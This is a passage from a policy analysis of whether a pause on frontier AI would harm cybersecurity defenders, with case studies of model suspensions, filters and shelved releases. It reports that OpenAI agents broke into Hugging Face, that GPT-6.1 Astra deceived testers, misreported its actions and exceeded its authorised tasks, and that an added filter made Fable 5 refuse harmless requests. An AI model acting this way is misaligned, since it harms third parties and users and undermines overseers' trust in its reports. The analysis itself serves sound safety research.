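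The dispute over the safeguards also provides a little evidence about what weaker models can do. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic later found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had good reason to want this result, since it was trying to get the order lifted. It had described the flaws it first reviewed as minor, simple and already known. Weaker models can evidently do some routine security work, but the episode doesn't show whether they can find a flaw like the one in OpenBSD.

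Three weeks before the order, Fort told officials at NATO headquarters that anyone whose defences depend on a single US company is "one government directive away from losing them". The suspension supports him on this point. ENISA would have been better off with a system it ran itself than with a cancelled invitation, though that system would not necessarily have been as good as Mythos 5.

A broader order might also cover purpose-built systems. Mayer Brown's lawyers warn that cloud products for finding software flaws could face the same treatment if the department extends its reasoning. They call its legal theory new because the department had long held that using software remotely doesn't count as an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

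Defenders still lost something after Fable 5 came back. To satisfy the government, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also stops a larger number of harmless programming requests, which go to Opus 4.8 instead. *Fable's return and fallout* reports complaints that Fable 5 now also refused basic biology questions. So ordinary developers got back a model that was less useful for security work, while approved organisations got Mythos 5. Defenders could therefore lose very different amounts from the same pause, because some may never have been allowed to use the best model.

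There was a small example of the second policy in the same month. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 first to partners the government had approved, and more widely in the following weeks. For a few weeks, defenders outside that group had to work with older models even though a better one was ready.

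### The delay of Astra and the shelving of GPT-6.1

OpenAI's own pause is a closer test. After its agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It kept a large reinforcement-learning run for future versions of Astra on hold until 28 August. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, and Astra reached its first users in September.

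In August, during that delay, OpenAI gave approved defenders a new specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. It outscored GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, but Astra later outscored Sol by more than six times as much. By this measure, the delay withheld far more capability from defenders than the new model gave them. However, ExploitGym measures the ability to build attacks, which is the skill that made OpenAI cautious. A public release would also have given Astra to any attackers who found a way around its safeguards.

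On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, and in some of them it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short in both areas.

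In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it made from the existing GPT-6 Astra. So OpenAI still gave defenders a better specialised model after shelving its newer general one. This fits the first row of gains expected in a pause, when a developer keeps training the base it already has.

It is only weak evidence about a real pause, though. GPT-6 Cyber came about two months after Astra, so its base was nearly new, and it doesn't show how much OpenAI could still add in the third year of a pause. OpenAI's work on other general models also continued. It had introduced two, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and a spokesperson said that others would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. By December AISI had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. To know what defenders lost when OpenAI shelved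 GPT-6.1 Astra, one would have to compare GPT-6 Cyber with a cyber version of that model.

That comparison might be less favourable to the newer model than its general ability suggests. A security agent that exceeds its authority can damage the network it is meant to protect, or break into somebody else's. If its reports are inaccurate, someone has to redo the work to check them. GPT-6 Cyber left an out-of-scope service alone in 99.93% of one set of tests, even without special safety instructions, according to Help Net Security. That is still about one violation in every 1,400 tests, which could add up for a company running thousands of agents. But a model that was much worse at this would be hard to use.

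### Whether attackers would stop too

If a pause bound everyone, attackers and defenders would both lose access to future general models. Both sides could still improve their tools by fine-tuning existing models and building better software around them. Supporting the third premise would then require a reason to think that defenders benefit more from new general models than attackers do.

Heldt and colleagues' results don't suggest that either attackers or defenders benefit more in general. They tested open-weight and closed models on both attack and repair in five software environments that had never been public. The models scored higher on repair than on attack in two environments and lower in three. The balance seems to depend on the software and the type of flaw. The attack and repair scores are also hard to compare, because one task may have been easier to score well on.

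A pause for everyone could even help defenders, by giving them time to fix the flaws that existing models can find. Let c be the number of flaws that new code brings within reach of attackers' models each year, n the number of older flaws that better models bring within reach, and φ the share of reachable flaws that defenders fix each year. Over time, the number of unfixed flaws within attackers' reach settles at:

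S = (c + n)/φ

Suppose c and n are both 60 and defenders fix 30% of the reachable flaws each year, so S is 400. A pause for everyone would reduce n to zero and S to 200. For defenders to do as well without a pause, the new models would have to help them fix 60% a year. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that faster discovery helps defenders only if repair speeds up with it.

The formula leaves out flaws that attackers find without AI. A skilled intelligence agency may know of flaws that no current model can find but that a better general model could expose. The agency would keep that advantage throughout the pause. This is probably the best reason to think that even a pause for everyone would leave security defenders worse off.

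The third premise is much stronger if some developers ignore the pause. Many leading open-weight models, including the GLM and DeepSeek families, come from Chinese companies, which an agreement among US companies wouldn't bind. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by 6 to 7 months on cyber tasks, an estimate cited in *SoK* (2026). Let L be that gap in months and v the speed at which open-weight models advance, as a fraction of the frontier's pace before the pause. If the frontier stops, they catch up after:

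t = L/v

If open models are 7 months behind closed models when a pause begins, they would catch up in 7 months at the frontier's previous pace, or in 14 months at half that pace. Both are very short compared with a ten-year pause. Open models might take longer if some of their progress comes from imitating closed models, because they would have no better closed model to imitate.

What defenders lose at that point depends on who is catching up. Mythos Preview gave selected companies a few months to fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Open-weight models that caught up would end that kind of head start, but defenders could download them too, so their own tools would keep improving. AISLE's system, for example, would get better base models without any help from the companies that had paused. If a government developed a stronger model in secret, defenders elsewhere would lose the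 head start and get nothing in return. People who favour a pause therefore need it to cover such a government's training runs at least as much as OpenAI's.

Attackers don't gain much from a few months' lead unless they can use it before defenders install fixes. An attacker with only last year's open-weight model can still break into a hospital that hasn't updated its software since then. A pause on general models would change little for such a hospital or its attackers.

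### Findings that would change each conclusion

The most useful test would be the year-long trial of two copies of a purpose-built system, in which only one copy gets new models. If the copy with the old model found, say, nine tenths as many serious flaws as the other, people who think a pause would do defenders great harm should largely give up the second premise. If it stopped finding serious flaws after three months while the other copy kept finding them, people who think narrow tools are enough should expect a ten-year pause to harm defenders considerably.

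Two smaller disclosures would also help. If OpenAI showed that plain Astra finds nearly all of GPT-6 Cyber's 81 Firefox flaws with the same budget, that would mean most of the progress came from the general model. If AISLE revealed that it found its six curl flaws with an old, cheap model, that would support Fort's view considerably better than the CVEs alone do.

A pause would also hurt defenders less if maintainers remain years behind on fixing flaws that existing models have already found. It would hurt them more if a new general model speeds up repair more than discovery, because repair is where defenders most need help. To test this, researchers could give an old and a new general model the same backlog and count the correct fixes that reach users each month and survive fresh attacks.

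Investigations of attacks could provide evidence on the third premise. If investigators found that criminals mostly used open-weight models that had kept improving outside the pause, supporters would have to extend the pause to those developers or accept that it was helping attackers. If criminals were still using models from before the pause, and the number of successful attacks was falling, opponents could no longer argue that defenders were falling behind attackers.

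In biology, a pause that exempted scientific models would hinder defenders little if new scientific tools raised the share of working vaccine or antibody designs just as much when operated by an old general model as by a new one. It would hinder them more if the best new tools worked well only with a new general model.
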